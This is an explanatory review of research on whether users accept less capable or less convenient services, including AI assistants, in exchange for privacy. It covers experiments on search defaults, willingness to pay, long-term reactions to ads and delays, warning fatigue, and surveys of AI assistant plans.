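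Using an alternative search engine seems to affect people's choices much more than seeing it offered. Allcott and colleagues simulated a choice screen for new Chrome users and found that it raised Bing's share by only 1.3 points. When they made Bing the default first and showed the screen later, Google's share fell by 15 points, and users were no worse off on average. Unfamiliarity and doubts about quality therefore probably explain more of Google's lead than indifference to privacy does. However, the best evidence for this comes from Bing and Yandex, and neither is marketed on privacy.

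DuckDuckGo's market share is also an imperfect measure of demand for privacy, since people use it for other reasons too. Visits to its AI-free search page tripled after Google announced plans to put more AI into search, according to *DuckDuckGo triplica el tráfico de su buscador “sin IA”* (Luis A., 2026).

### Privacy that users did not have to choose

Apple added privacy protections to Safari, so the browser's existing users did not have to find a new one, judge its quality or change a setting. Since 2017 Safari has restricted the cookies, small files stored on a visitor's device, that let advertisers follow people from site to site. Since 2020 it has blocked nearly all of them by default. Some logins and embedded features stopped working properly, but the change mostly hurt advertisers, who lost data for targeting and measuring their ads.

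Everyone who kept Safari got this protection, including people who would never have looked for it. Most of them had no visible loss to accept, so their staying is weak evidence of how much loss users will tolerate. Google is still Safari's default search engine, under a deal that AdExchanger puts at $20 billion a year, so Apple's protection does not cover the searches.

### Private AI assistants

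DuckDuckGo, Brave and Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, now make similar promises about AI. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai passes questions to other companies' models after removing details that identify the user. Brave built its assistant, Leo, into its browser in 2023. According to YesPress, Brave does not record Leo chats or train on them. Proton launched Lumo in 2025. Lumo runs openly available models on servers that Proton controls, and encrypts saved chats so Proton cannot read them.

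How much quality users lose depends on how the product is designed. A Duck.ai user can still get answers from a well-known company's model, but without the personalisation that comes with an account. A Lumo user gives up the leading closed models. That is a larger loss for difficult work, but the user may not notice it when drafting an email.

Brave's search engine handled over 50 million searches and gave more than 15 million AI answers a day in autumn 2025, according to Thurrott's *Brave Now Has Over 100 Million Users*. The figures don't show how many people chose a private assistant over ChatGPT, since a search engine can show an AI answer to someone who only wanted links. StatCounter's search shares exclude AI assistants. DuckDuckGo may find it hard to win over some of its own users to AI, because visitors to its AI-free page presumably came to avoid it.

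## Experiments on what people give up for privacy

DuckDuckGo's market share reflects brand, habit and doubts about quality as well as demand for privacy. An experiment can isolate the demand for privacy by offering people two nearly identical products and charging a little more for the one that asks for less personal data.

Many of these experiments were designed to explain the *privacy paradox*, the gap between how much people say they care about privacy and how little they do to protect it. For example, Fuller, in a paper on digital privacy, cites a survey in which 66% of Americans did not want marketers to tailor offers to them, though most used search engines that track people for that purpose.

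*The Privacy Paradox* (Norberg, Horne and Horne, 2007) is usually cited as the first demonstration that people disclose significantly more personal details than they say they will. (*Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (2015), a review, also credits the term "privacy paradox" to a 2001 work by Brown.) The result means that people are poor at predicting what they will reveal. To learn what they would give up for privacy, researchers have to make them choose between privacy and something else they want.

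### Pizza for a friend's email address

*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2017) describes an experiment run while thousands of MIT students were receiving a digital wallet, an app for holding digital currency. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students free pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy.

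The pizza offer is a poor guide to how much students value the privacy of their own messages, because a classmate's email address is not much of a secret and any harm from revealing it falls on the classmate. Students' choice of wallet is better evidence because it affected their own data. The wallets differed in how well they protected students from companies, governments and the public. The researchers listed the wallets in random order, and the order influenced which one students picked, often against their stated preferences. Giving students more information about the privacy trade-offs did not help. In the World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?* (2017), Athey concluded that people seem unwilling to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy".

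### Shops that ask for more data

*Unwillingness to pay for privacy* (Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch, 2010) let 225 students in Berlin buy a DVD from either of two branches of the same retailer. Both branches required a name, a postal address and an email address. The Frankfurt branch also asked for date of birth and monthly income, while the Cologne branch asked for year of birth and favourite colour. The two order forms lay side by side. Buyers paid with their own money, with a €7 discount.

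When Frankfurt was €1 cheaper, 39 of 42 buyers chose it. When prices were equal, 15 chose Frankfurt and 17 chose Cologne. The nearly even split is more surprising, because Cologne offered more privacy at no extra cost. But with only 32 buyers, the share of students who would generally choose Cologne at equal prices could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

The follow-up questionnaire suggests that attitudes affected choices. At equal prices, 25 of the 32 buyers said they were less willing to reveal their income than their favourite colour, and 17 of those 25 had bought from Cologne, compared with none of the other seven. When Frankfurt was a euro cheaper, 35 of the 42 buyers said the same about their income, but only three of them had paid the extra euro. Some buyers may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had just done. Taken at face value, though, the answers suggest that most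 students minded revealing their income, but not enough to pay a euro to avoid it.

That still leaves eight students who disliked revealing their income and did so for no discount. All 13 Frankfurt buyers in this group who expressed a clear view were dissatisfied with the shop's privacy. They didn't protect themselves by lying. Only one student in the whole experiment left the income field blank, and the other buyers entered plausible amounts.

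Preibusch later ran a larger experiment with two other colleagues, summarised in his post *Privacy economics* on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper. They invited 443 people to a laboratory in Berlin to buy cinema tickets from one of two sellers. One seller also demanded a mobile phone number, or permission to send marketing emails. At equal prices, between 62% and 83% of buyers chose the seller that asked for less. When that seller charged €0.50 more, 29% still chose it to keep their phone number private, and 9% to avoid marketing emails. A field experiment with over 2,300 people, who made only 139 purchases, showed the same pattern.

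Most people take privacy when it is free, and a minority pay a small amount for it. Schreiner, Hess and Fathianpour similarly describe earlier research in which some internet users would pay nothing for privacy protection and others a few cents. The kind of data also matters, since three times as many ticket buyers paid to withhold a phone number as paid to avoid marketing emails.

### Privacy ratings beside the price

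In the Berlin shops, buyers could see which data a seller wanted but not how the seller would use it. *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people would pay more if they could compare sellers' privacy policies at a glance. The researchers built a shopping search engine that showed a rating of each policy, of up to four green boxes, beside the price.

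Participants used their own credit cards to buy a pack of batteries and a sex toy, each costing about $15, from real online shops. The researchers paid them $45 afterwards, so they kept whatever they didn't spend. The cheapest shop came first in the search results and had no privacy rating. The next three each cost roughly 25 cents more than the one before and had progressively better ratings. One group saw the ratings, displayed as green boxes, and another saw only the prices. A third group saw the same boxes but was told they rated how accessible each site was to people with impaired sight.

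| What the green boxes meant | Bought batteries from a rated shop | Bought the sex toy from a rated shop |
|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 11% | 16% |
| Accessibility | 25% | 28% |
| Privacy | 79% | 67% |

The accessibility group rules out a general preference for shops with green boxes. People who saw privacy ratings paid on average 59 cents more for the batteries and 62 cents more for the sex toy than people who saw only prices, about 4% in each case. The researchers chose the sex toy as an embarrassing purchase, but the premium for it was almost the same as for the batteries. Participants probably followed the rating without working out how much harm a leak of each purchase would do.

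The experiment does not show the most that people would pay, because the best-rated of the first four shops cost only about 75 cents more than the cheapest, which left little room for a larger premium. The sample was also small, at 16 people per group by design. Participants cared more about privacy than average, because the researchers had screened out the 12.5% of applicants who saw little or no privacy risk in online shopping. The $45 participants received also more than covered both purchases.

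### One choice with two prices

The shopping experiments measure willingness to pay for privacy, because people start without it and can buy it. *What is privacy worth* compared this with willingness to accept money to give privacy up, changing only what people held at the start. At a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, research assistants gave 349 women a gift card for completing a short survey. The choice was always between an anonymous $10 card and a $12 card whose purchases the researchers would link to the shopper's name. Some women received one of the cards and could swap it for the other, while others picked one.

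| Starting point | Chose the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Held the anonymous card, could swap | 52.1% |
| Held neither, read about the anonymous card first | 42.2% |
| Held neither, read about the identified card first | 26.7% |
| Held the identified card, could swap | 9.7% |

Both cards were within arm's reach, so the effort of swapping cannot explain the difference. Confusion cannot explain it either, because when the researchers offered another group a $12 anonymous card or a $10 identified one, 95.7% chose the anonymous card, which was both more valuable and more private.

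To convert these shares into dollar values, the researchers assumed that anonymity was worth exactly $2 to everyone who chose it and nothing to everyone else. On that assumption, women who started with anonymity valued it at $1.04 on average (0.52 × $2), and women who had to give up money for it valued it at about $0.19. The first value is 5.47 times the second, compared with an average ratio of 2.92 for ordinary private goods. The dollar amounts are only illustrative, because the experiment tested no sum other than $2.

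According to standard economic theory, the starting card should make no difference. Every woman could end up with either card, and the researchers assigned starting cards at random, so the groups should have had similar tastes on average. If privacy had a single price, about the same share of each group would have chosen the anonymous card. Instead, the share ranged from a tenth to half depending on the starting card. Among women who started with neither card, it differed by 15 points depending on which card they read about first, though that difference was only marginally significant.

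A survey or market can therefore show how many people accept a particular offer from a particular starting point, but no starting point is neutral, so none reveals the "real" price. In *Your browsing behavior for a big mac* (2013), for example, web users in Spain valued their browsing history at about €7 and offline details such as their age and address at about €25. These are the amounts they would accept to sell the data, and they would probably have paid much less to protect it.

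Companies choose the default settings for their users. An assistant that stores conversations by default puts users in the position of the women who started with the identified card, only a tenth of whom paid to switch. The gift-card researchers also suggest that people who feel they have little privacy value it less, and so give away still more.

### An AI that might leak your data

A personalised AI assistant can improve by collecting more data, but none of these products did. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) included that improvement in an online experiment with 610 people, using small but real payments.

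Participants chose between two baskets of products on an invented shopping site. The standard basket earned them 20 coins, worth 40 cents. A basket personalised by AI earned 35 coins but required them to submit three pieces of personal information. This information might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then charge them 30 coins more for a product in the next stage. Some participants were asked for their age, gender and income range, and others for their attitudes to risk, waiting and sharing, which the researchers had measured beforehand.

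A third group also submitted their age, gender and income range but faced no leak. Instead, a lottery decided whether the algorithm would charge them the extra 30 coins. The money at stake was the same, so any difference between this group and the others measures dislike of the leak itself. Half of each group knew the chance of the extra charge was 30%, and the other half knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.

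| What could trigger the extra charge | Chose AI, chance known | Chose AI, chance vague |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | about 50% | 56% |
| Leak of attitudes | about 50% | 42% |
| Leak of age, gender and income | about 50% | 34% |

With a known chance of 30%, the AI basket was worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, six more than the standard basket. A person who cared only about average earnings and privacy would have refused it only if avoiding the leak was worth at least six coins, or 12 cents. About half of the participants refused, but just as many refused when the choice was only a lottery, with no leak, so they evidently disliked the gamble and the leak had no measurable effect.

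When the probability was vague, the leak did put people off. The researchers suggest that people assumed the worst. At a 50% probability, the AI basket is worth only 20 coins, the same as the standard one, so even a slight dislike of leaks is enough to make people choose the standard basket. Vagueness alone did not reduce AI use, since the lottery group used the AI slightly more when the probability was vague. The gap between 42% and 34% could be random variation, as each group had only about 100 people.

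Real users almost never know the odds of a leak, so the vague version is more realistic. In that version, about one person in five (the gap between 56% and 34%) gave up a better basket to avoid a leak of their age, gender and income. This is one of the few direct measurements of people accepting a less useful AI service for privacy, although they gave up at most 30 cents.

The researchers then offered participants a privacy label for a second round with a new site and a new AI. Participants bid between 0 and 30 coins, and the computer drew a random price in the same range. Anyone who had bid at least that price got the label and paid the drawn price, not their bid. Bidding more than the label is worth to you risks overpaying, and bidding less risks missing a bargain, so the best strategy is to bid its true value. For a person who cares about average earnings and privacy, that value is:

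best bid = the smaller of 15 and (30 × p + c)

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance of a leak, and c is how much they dislike a leak apart from the money. The bid should never exceed 15 because the AI basket earns only 15 coins more than the standard one. People who had refused the AI should bid 15, and people who had used it should bid less. For example, someone who sees a 30% chance of a leak and dislikes it only for the money should bid 9.

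The average bid was close to 15 coins, but people who had used the AI bid 17.7 and people who had refused it bid 13.6, the reverse of the prediction. The users bid more than the label could earn them. The researchers conclude that people will pay the full cost of avoiding leaks, and somewhat more for certainty.

There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. The scale ran from 0 to 30, so the optimum of 15 was also its midpoint, and participants who had no idea what to bid and settled near the middle would appear to have bid almost optimally. The lottery group also bid about as much to escape the surcharge as the other groups bid to escape a leak, so most of the bid paid for removing a financial risk. A privacy effect appeared only after the researchers revealed who had been unlucky, when people whose data had leaked raised their bids by about three coins and people who had lost the lottery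 barely changed theirs.

The label guaranteed that no leak would occur, and the experiment gave participants no reason to doubt it. Real privacy labels, such as those in Apple's app store, do not always match what the apps' privacy policies allow. A leak in the experiment would also cost a known amount within minutes, while the harm from a real leak is uncertain and may come years later. Erlei and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on what a verified label could achieve. A private AI assistant can usually offer only a promise, or technical protection that few users can check.

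### Smart-Scan and the location of the server

Laws can make a promise more credible. Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, asked 1,734 people in the United States and Europe whether they would use Smart-Scan, a fictional AI tool that reads their emails and helps them write better ones. The researchers varied whether the tool was on by default, how much they said about the privacy risks, and whether the data would be stored on servers in the EU, the United States or Hong Kong.

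Compared with servers in Hong Kong, EU servers raised willingness to use the tool by 11 percentage points and American servers by 7. Part of this came from a preference for servers in one's own region, which was clear only among Americans. Adjusting for that preference reduced the EU's advantage to 8 points. The researchers attribute this advantage to Europe's stricter data protection law, but some participants may have distrusted Hong Kong regardless of what they knew about its laws.

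Having the tool on by default made no detectable difference, whereas starting points had strong effects in the gift-card and Bing experiments. This is probably because Smart-Scan was hypothetical. Respondents had nothing real to lose or keep, and they had to think about the question to answer it, so they could not accept the default through inattention. More detail about the risks also made no difference in the main analysis, but it lowered willingness when the researchers applied stricter rules on whose answers to count.

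Existing attitudes mattered far more. Adding measures of trust, appetite for risk, privacy concerns and views on AI to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained from 5.5% to 30%. People who did not trust websites to limit further uses of their data and people who worried about AI in general were less willing to adopt the tool.

### Why people say one thing and do another

People's preference for privacy seems to be real but usually small, and a euro or the odds of a known gamble can easily outweigh it. The best test of whether people care is a more private option that costs nothing extra, since anyone with even a slight preference should take it, and most ticket buyers did. Indifference would be the simplest explanation for giving up privacy, but the main evidence for it comes from the Berlin DVD buyers, only 32 of whom bought at equal prices.

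If people instead don't know what sellers do, telling them should change their choices even when prices stay the same. This happened with the shoppers who saw green boxes, but not with the MIT students, and mostly not with the people considering Smart-Scan. The boxes compared one shop with another, so a worried shopper could act on them immediately. A longer warning about a single product can worry people, but it doesn't show them a better one. An AI company that wants credit for its privacy rules would probably gain more from a rating that also covers its rivals than from a longer explanation of its own policy.

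Small frictions clearly influence choices, as the order of the wallets showed. A test of this explanation has to vary only effort, and randomizing the order comes close to that. Friction can't explain the DVD or gift-card results, because choosing privacy in those experiments took no more work than giving it up.

People may also doubt that paying for privacy will get them any. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. On average, the users doubted that their conversations would stay private, and 82% rated such conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They also objected to giving a chatbot access to their search history, emails or devices, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. The Spanish web users, by contrast, had listed better service among the things they would most like in exchange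 for their data. The ChatGPT users were more comfortable with sharing their conversations if there was consent, anonymisation or the removal of identifying details, but who received the data and in which country made no detectable difference. This seems to conflict with the Smart-Scan result, although Tran and colleagues asked whether sharing was acceptable, not whether people would use a product.

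To isolate the effect of distrust, researchers would have to sell the same protection once as a company's promise and once as a guarantee, then compare the bids. The difference would show how much a company loses because customers do not believe it. The Data-Dollars experiment sold only the guarantee.

Resignation would mean that people care about privacy but have stopped trying to protect it. It could explain why 47% of the ChatGPT users discussed their health with a chatbot that they did not expect to keep it private, though they may simply have found the advice worth the risk. In the Data-Dollars experiment, people whose data had leaked in the first round had six times the odds of using the AI in the second, which the researchers tentatively link to habituation or resignation. But only people who had used the AI in the first round could suffer a leak, so the result may just show that people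 who like AI use it again. Leaks were random among users, so a fair test would compare users who suffered a leak with users who did not. The published regression instead compares those who suffered a leak with everyone else, including people who had refused the AI. The higher bids after a leak suggest that people were not resigned, since those who had given up on privacy would be unlikely to offer more for it.

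## How tolerance changes when a worse service lasts

Most of the experiments so far gave people a single choice or a few weeks with a worse product, but a company that adopts a safety or privacy rule usually keeps it for years. Over that time users may get used to the loss (*habituation*). They may also take months to notice that a product has become less useful and then leave gradually, much as people in the Bing experiment gradually returned to Google in the two months after their default changed. A short test therefore overstates how many users a company will lose if most of them get used to the loss, and understates it if they leave slowly.

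Google, Pandora and Facebook have tested how users respond to delays or advertisements. These changes don't protect users, so the results are better evidence of how a reaction develops over time than of how large the reaction to a safeguard would be.

### Slower search results

*Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) describes experiments in which Google slowed its search page for some users. A delay of 50 milliseconds had no recorded effect over four weeks, and a delay of 100 milliseconds reduced daily searches per user by 0.20%. Google tested two longer delays for six weeks and tracked the users who had been in the test from the start.

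| Change in daily searches per user | 200 ms delay | 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 3 | −0.22% | −0.44% |
| Weeks 4 to 6 | −0.36% | −0.74% |
| Five weeks after the delay ended | not reported | −0.21% |

Few people would consciously notice a delay of under half a second, but users searched less the longer they were exposed to it. In both groups, the drop in searches grew by about two-thirds between the first three weeks and the next three. Six weeks was too short to show where the drop would level off.

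After Google removed the 400-millisecond delay, users who had experienced it still searched 0.21% less than the control group over the next five weeks. Some had evidently changed their habits, either by using another search engine or by searching less. A company that relaxes an unpopular rule may likewise have to wait for its users to come back.

### Learning to ignore advertisements

Google's advertising researchers use the same comparison to measure what users learn during a test. During the test, the two groups see different pages, so a difference in behavior reflects both their reaction to the current page and what they learned from earlier ones. Once both groups see the same page again, any remaining difference comes from learning.

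*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) also describes a way to measure learning before a test ends. Google shows the altered page to a second group but picks new people for it every day. These people haven't had time to learn from the page, so the difference in behavior between the two groups shows how much the long-term users have learned.

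In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) used these methods to study how readily people click on search advertisements, usually over about three months. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. They report that it rose or fell depending on the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked, including the pages these led to. The long-term effects on phones were strong enough that Google halved the number of advertisements there over two years, and the researchers say that both users and the business benefited.

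People who have learned to ignore advertisements may be less annoyed by them, but Google still loses the clicks. Similarly, if an AI assistant often refuses medical questions, its users may stop asking them. The company would then record fewer refusals and could mistake this for better service. To check, it could lift the refusal rule for everyone in a test and see whether people who had been under the rule still asked fewer medical questions than people who had not.

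### Pandora's extra advertisements

The free version of Pandora, an American music streaming service, interrupts the music with audio advertisements. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. A control group of 18 million heard the usual number of advertisements. Nine other groups of about 1.8 million each had three, four or six breaks an hour, with either one advertisement per break, two per break, or alternating breaks of one and two. Everyone stayed in the same group for all 21 months.

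Pandora changed the number of advertisements only in its mobile app and could not always find one to play, so the groups differed less than planned. The control group heard an average of 3.6 advertisements an hour, the group with the fewest heard 2.7, and the group with the most heard 5.0. In the final month, the group with the fewest advertisements listened for 1.8% more hours than the control group, and the group with the most listened for 2.9% fewer. These gaps grew gradually and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months.

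Even after 21 months, people who heard 84% more advertisements listened only about 4.5% less. Listeners became less tolerant with time, but most still put up with the interruptions.

The researchers estimated that each additional advertisement per hour reduced listening time on Pandora by 2.1%, give or take about 0.2 points. The relationship was nearly linear across all the groups, with no acceleration in losses over a near-doubling of advertisements. Google's Pandu Nayak, by contrast, had warned that larger losses in search quality might drive away disproportionately many users. Splitting the same number of advertisements into more and shorter breaks made little difference.

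Of the listening hours Pandora lost, 42% came from people using it on fewer days and 40% from people who did not use it at all in the final month. Shorter listening on the days when people used it explained only about 18%. A company that judged a new restriction on its AI assistant by conversation length could similarly miss most of the damage.

More advertisements also led some people to pay $4.99 a month to avoid them. Each additional advertisement per hour raised the share of subscribers by about 0.14 percentage points. Listeners aged 55 and over were twice as likely to subscribe in response as those aged 13 to 24, who were more likely to leave. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024) reports a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening again took over a year to settle, but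 the effect on subscriptions took less than six months. People have to decide to subscribe, whereas they can listen a little less each month without deciding to.

One of the researchers on the first experiment works for Sirius XM Pandora, and their agreement with the company barred them from discussing what it should do with the results. The main estimates are still hard to dispute because the experiment was large and used random assignment.

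### What a short test misses

In the first month of Pandora's test, a 1% increase in advertisements reduced listening by about 0.02%. By the end, the same increase reduced it by about 0.07%. One additional advertisement per hour was an increase of 27.6%, so the measured loss was:

first month: 27.6 × 0.02% ≈ 0.55%

final month: 27.6 × 0.07% ≈ 1.9%

The second figure is close to the researchers' direct estimate of 2.1%. A one-month test would have measured less than a third of the eventual loss, and a two-week test probably no more than that.

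For the months in between, it is reasonable to borrow the shape that Google's researchers found, with a reaction that is fast at first and then slows. A curve that starts at 0.02, ends at 0.07 and is nearly flat after 12 to 15 months is:

effect in month t = 0.07 − 0.05 × e^(−(t − 1)/5)

The 5 sets the pace. It means that about 63% of the remaining gap closes every five months. For one additional advertisement per hour, the curve gives:

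| Length of test | Loss of listening time measured | Share of the eventual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.55% | 29% |
| 3 months | 1.0% | 52% |
| 6 months | 1.4% | 74% |
| 12 months | 1.8% | 92% |

Users of other products will react at a different pace, so these percentages are not a general correction factor. But they allow a rough estimate for the test in which Google weakened its search rankings for about three months and lost 0.66% to 0.99% of revenue. If searchers reacted at the pace of Pandora's listeners, that was about half of the eventual loss, which would be 1.3% to 1.9%, still small for so large a drop in quality.

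Comparing users who happened to get a worse service with users who got a better one, instead of running an experiment, can overstate the effect of the worse service. Goli and colleagues made this comparison within their control group, whose members heard different numbers of advertisements for reasons unrelated to the experiment. Depending on the statistical method, they estimated that each additional advertisement reduced listening time by 3.5%, 6.3% or 11.5%, compared with 2.1% in the experiment. Part of the error arose because advertisers limit how often one person hears the same advertisement. People who listened all day used up the supply and so heard fewer advertisements per hour, which made it look as if fewer advertisements had caused them to listen more.

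Comparing AI users who meet many refusals with users who meet few would probably also mislead, because people who ask about risky subjects differ from people who don't. Pandora's listeners reacted too slowly for a short experiment to measure the effect, and too subtly for a comparison without an experiment to detect it. A company that wants to know how a safeguard affects use therefore has to leave a random group of users without it for a long time, which may be unacceptable when the safeguard prevents serious harm.

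### Facebook users who never saw advertisements

Facebook has run such a test since 2013, showing almost no advertisements to a random 0.5% of its users, selected when they open their accounts. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues offered 53,166 people in 13 countries money in 2022 to stop using Facebook for a month. Each person got one offer, the equivalent of $5 to $100, with a small chance that it would be carried out.

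Among people who saw advertisements, the median person wanted $31.04 a month to give up Facebook, compared with $31.95 among people who saw none. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the data rule out a loss of value much larger than $3 a month. Yet people who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. The researchers suggest that advertisements may lead people to other websites.

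This looks like evidence that people can live with a worse service for years and value it as much as ever, but the survey covered only people who had used Facebook in the past month. It therefore left out anyone whom advertisements had driven away, whereas Pandora's figures included listeners who had stopped. The people who saw advertisements had also never known Facebook without them, so they had not lost anything. Users sometimes react immediately when they lose an established feature, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and a fifth had done so during the research.

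### Warnings that people stop heeding

Habituation causes a different problem when people get used to the protection itself. A security warning, for example, works only if people read it and act on it. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tested 102 students over 15 weekdays to see how long they would keep doing so.

Each day the students chose three of ten little-known Android apps from an online store, installed them and ranked them. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had instructions to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. They had passed a quiz on these rules, and they risked losing course credit if they reviewed too many apps that broke them. The researchers secretly ran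 the store, and the apps were safe.

At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings changed in appearance each time rejected 76%.

Each warning did little harm, but the effect accumulated. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional unchanging warning multiplied the odds that a student would reject a risky app by e^(−0.027), or about 0.97. The average student saw about 71 warnings, and e^(−0.027 × 71) is about 0.15. Odds that began at 8 to 1 therefore fell to about 1.2 to 1, so students went from rejecting 89% of risky apps to rejecting 54%.

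In a survey at the end, the students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average. Some may have concluded that the warnings were exaggerated, since nothing bad happened to people who ignored them. But nothing bad happened to students with changing warnings either, and their compliance fell less, so lapses of attention probably explain much of the decline. Nearly two-thirds of the warnings listed only harmless permissions, which also gave everyone practice in clicking past them.

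People can get used to a warning very quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning. According to *The Fog of Warnings*, habituation to ordinary notifications can also carry over to security warnings, even when people can tell the two apart, and making warnings look or work differently reduces the problem. People probably also become heavily habituated to banners that ask them to accept tracking, because they see similar ones on many websites and usually just want to read the page.

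Attention to warnings partly recovers after a break. Vance and colleagues found that students were more likely to heed a warning after at least a day without one, so showing fewer warnings should make each of them more effective. An AI assistant that ends every answer with the same sentence about possible mistakes will probably teach its users to skip it. The same problem affects the proposal by Yona, Geva and Matias that models should give doubtful answers and say how doubtful they are. Users are likely to keep noticing these statements of doubt only if the model omits them when it is confident.

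A refusal does not wear off as a warning does, because the user has no button to click past it. The protection lasts, but the user has to rephrase the request or take it to another product every time. If users react to interruptions as Pandora's listeners did, they will use a product that shows warnings less as the months pass, while those who stay take less and less notice of the warnings.

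## Choice experiments with AI assistant plans

Outside researchers mostly ask people to choose between hypothetical subscription plans, because they can't make ChatGPT worse for a random group of users to see how those users respond, as Google and Pandora could with their own services. They can use these surveys to estimate how much people would pay per month for a promise such as privacy. To measure how much capability people would give up for that promise, a survey must also make the plan that includes it less capable, and few have done so.

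### What users say privacy is worth

Zou ran the choice experiment in June 2026 with 1,999 American users from an online panel, and weighted their answers to match AI users as a whole. In each of the six choices, the two plans varied at random in monthly price and in whether human reviewers would read conversations, the company would train its models on them, and answers would contain sponsored content.

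| Promise | Value per month | Effect on the chance of choosing the plan | Share of choices where it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | +11.6 points | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | +6.7 points | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | +3.1 points | 16% |
| Price lower by $1 | | about +1 point | 38% (any price difference) |

Users would pay nearly four times as much to avoid human review of their conversations as to keep the conversations out of training data, although public debate concentrates on training. Between the least and most sensitive tasks people use AI for, the value of avoiding human review rises from $9.45 to $15.24 a month, and the value of avoiding training rises from $2.42 to $4.35. The value of avoiding sponsored answers hardly changes. But a promise of no human review can conflict with safety, because it would stop a company's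 staff from checking conversations that look dangerous.

Price was the main reason for more choices than any single privacy feature, but a one-dollar difference in price changed the chance of choosing a plan by only about one percentage point. Zou calculates the dollar value of each promise by dividing its weight by the weight of price, so a weak reaction to price makes every promise look more valuable. If people reacted twice as strongly when spending their own money, avoiding human review would be worth $5.60 instead of $11.20. Correcting for the 21% average overstatement that Schmidt and Bijmolt found would lower the value only to about $9.30.

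Some evidence suggests people mind price more than this. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of AI chat assistant users, asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%, which is $5 on a $20 plan. Only 43.5% would keep their plan, while 21.7% would move to a cheaper one, 20.3% would switch to a rival company, and 14.5% would give up AI altogether. These answers are hypothetical too, and some are probably protests, since few subscribers would really give up AI over $5.

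Zou's dollar values are averages, which can hide large differences between people. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment on eleven ethical principles for AI with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Privacy, fairness and transparency ranked highest overall, but the largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. If Zou's respondents were split in the same way, the $2.97 for avoiding training could be an average of roughly $0 for 47% of them and $5.60 for the rest. Promising not to train on user data would then help a company keep only some of its users, and raising the price by $2.97 to cover the cost would annoy the others.

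Zou works for Profound, a marketing company whose *Platform choice, privacy and task allocation in the consumer AI assistant market* presents the study as the company's own research. The company's involvement doesn't obviously favour one privacy feature over another, but it is a reason for other researchers to repeat the experiment.

### Concern, knowledge and action

More than 80% of Zou's respondents said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Zou attributes this gap, known as the privacy paradox, to ignorance. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trains on their conversations. Christakis (2026) reports in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that every major provider now trains on consumer chats by default.

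Zou counted how many of five protective tools each person had used, such as deleting their chat history, using a temporary chat or paying for a more private plan. Other things being equal, people who knew their assistant's training policy had used 0.34 more tools than people who did not. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with 0.17 more tools. Zou concludes that privacy behaviour is "an information problem, not a preference problem".

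That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Knowledge is measured as yes or no and concern on five levels, so going from the lowest to the highest concern corresponds to 4 × 0.17 = 0.68 more tools, twice the effect of knowledge. Knowledge looks more important partly because most people are already near the top of the concern scale. Knowledge may be a result of protective behaviour as well as a cause, because someone who opens the settings to delete their history may learn about training there. Together, the factors Zou measured explain only 18% of the variation in how many tools people use.

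Some people may also prefer not to know the risks. Erlei and colleagues cite an experiment by Sachs and Schnurr in which people facing possible losses from a privacy violation avoided finding out how likely it was. Telling users about a training policy would have little effect on people who avoid such information.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults whether they would hand over tasks such as booking travel or managing money to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on the user's behalf. People who trusted the agent, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money were more willing. Privacy concern again made no independent difference to what people said they would do. But the analysis held trust constant, so it would miss part of the effect if people who worry about privacy are less willing because they trust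 the agent less.

### Does using an assistant create trust?

ChatGPT is the main assistant of 58% of Zou's respondents, Gemini of 25% and Anthropic's Claude of 7%. Claude does better on trust. Among people who ranked both, 59% placed Claude above ChatGPT. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users and 41% of people who knew of it but had never used it.

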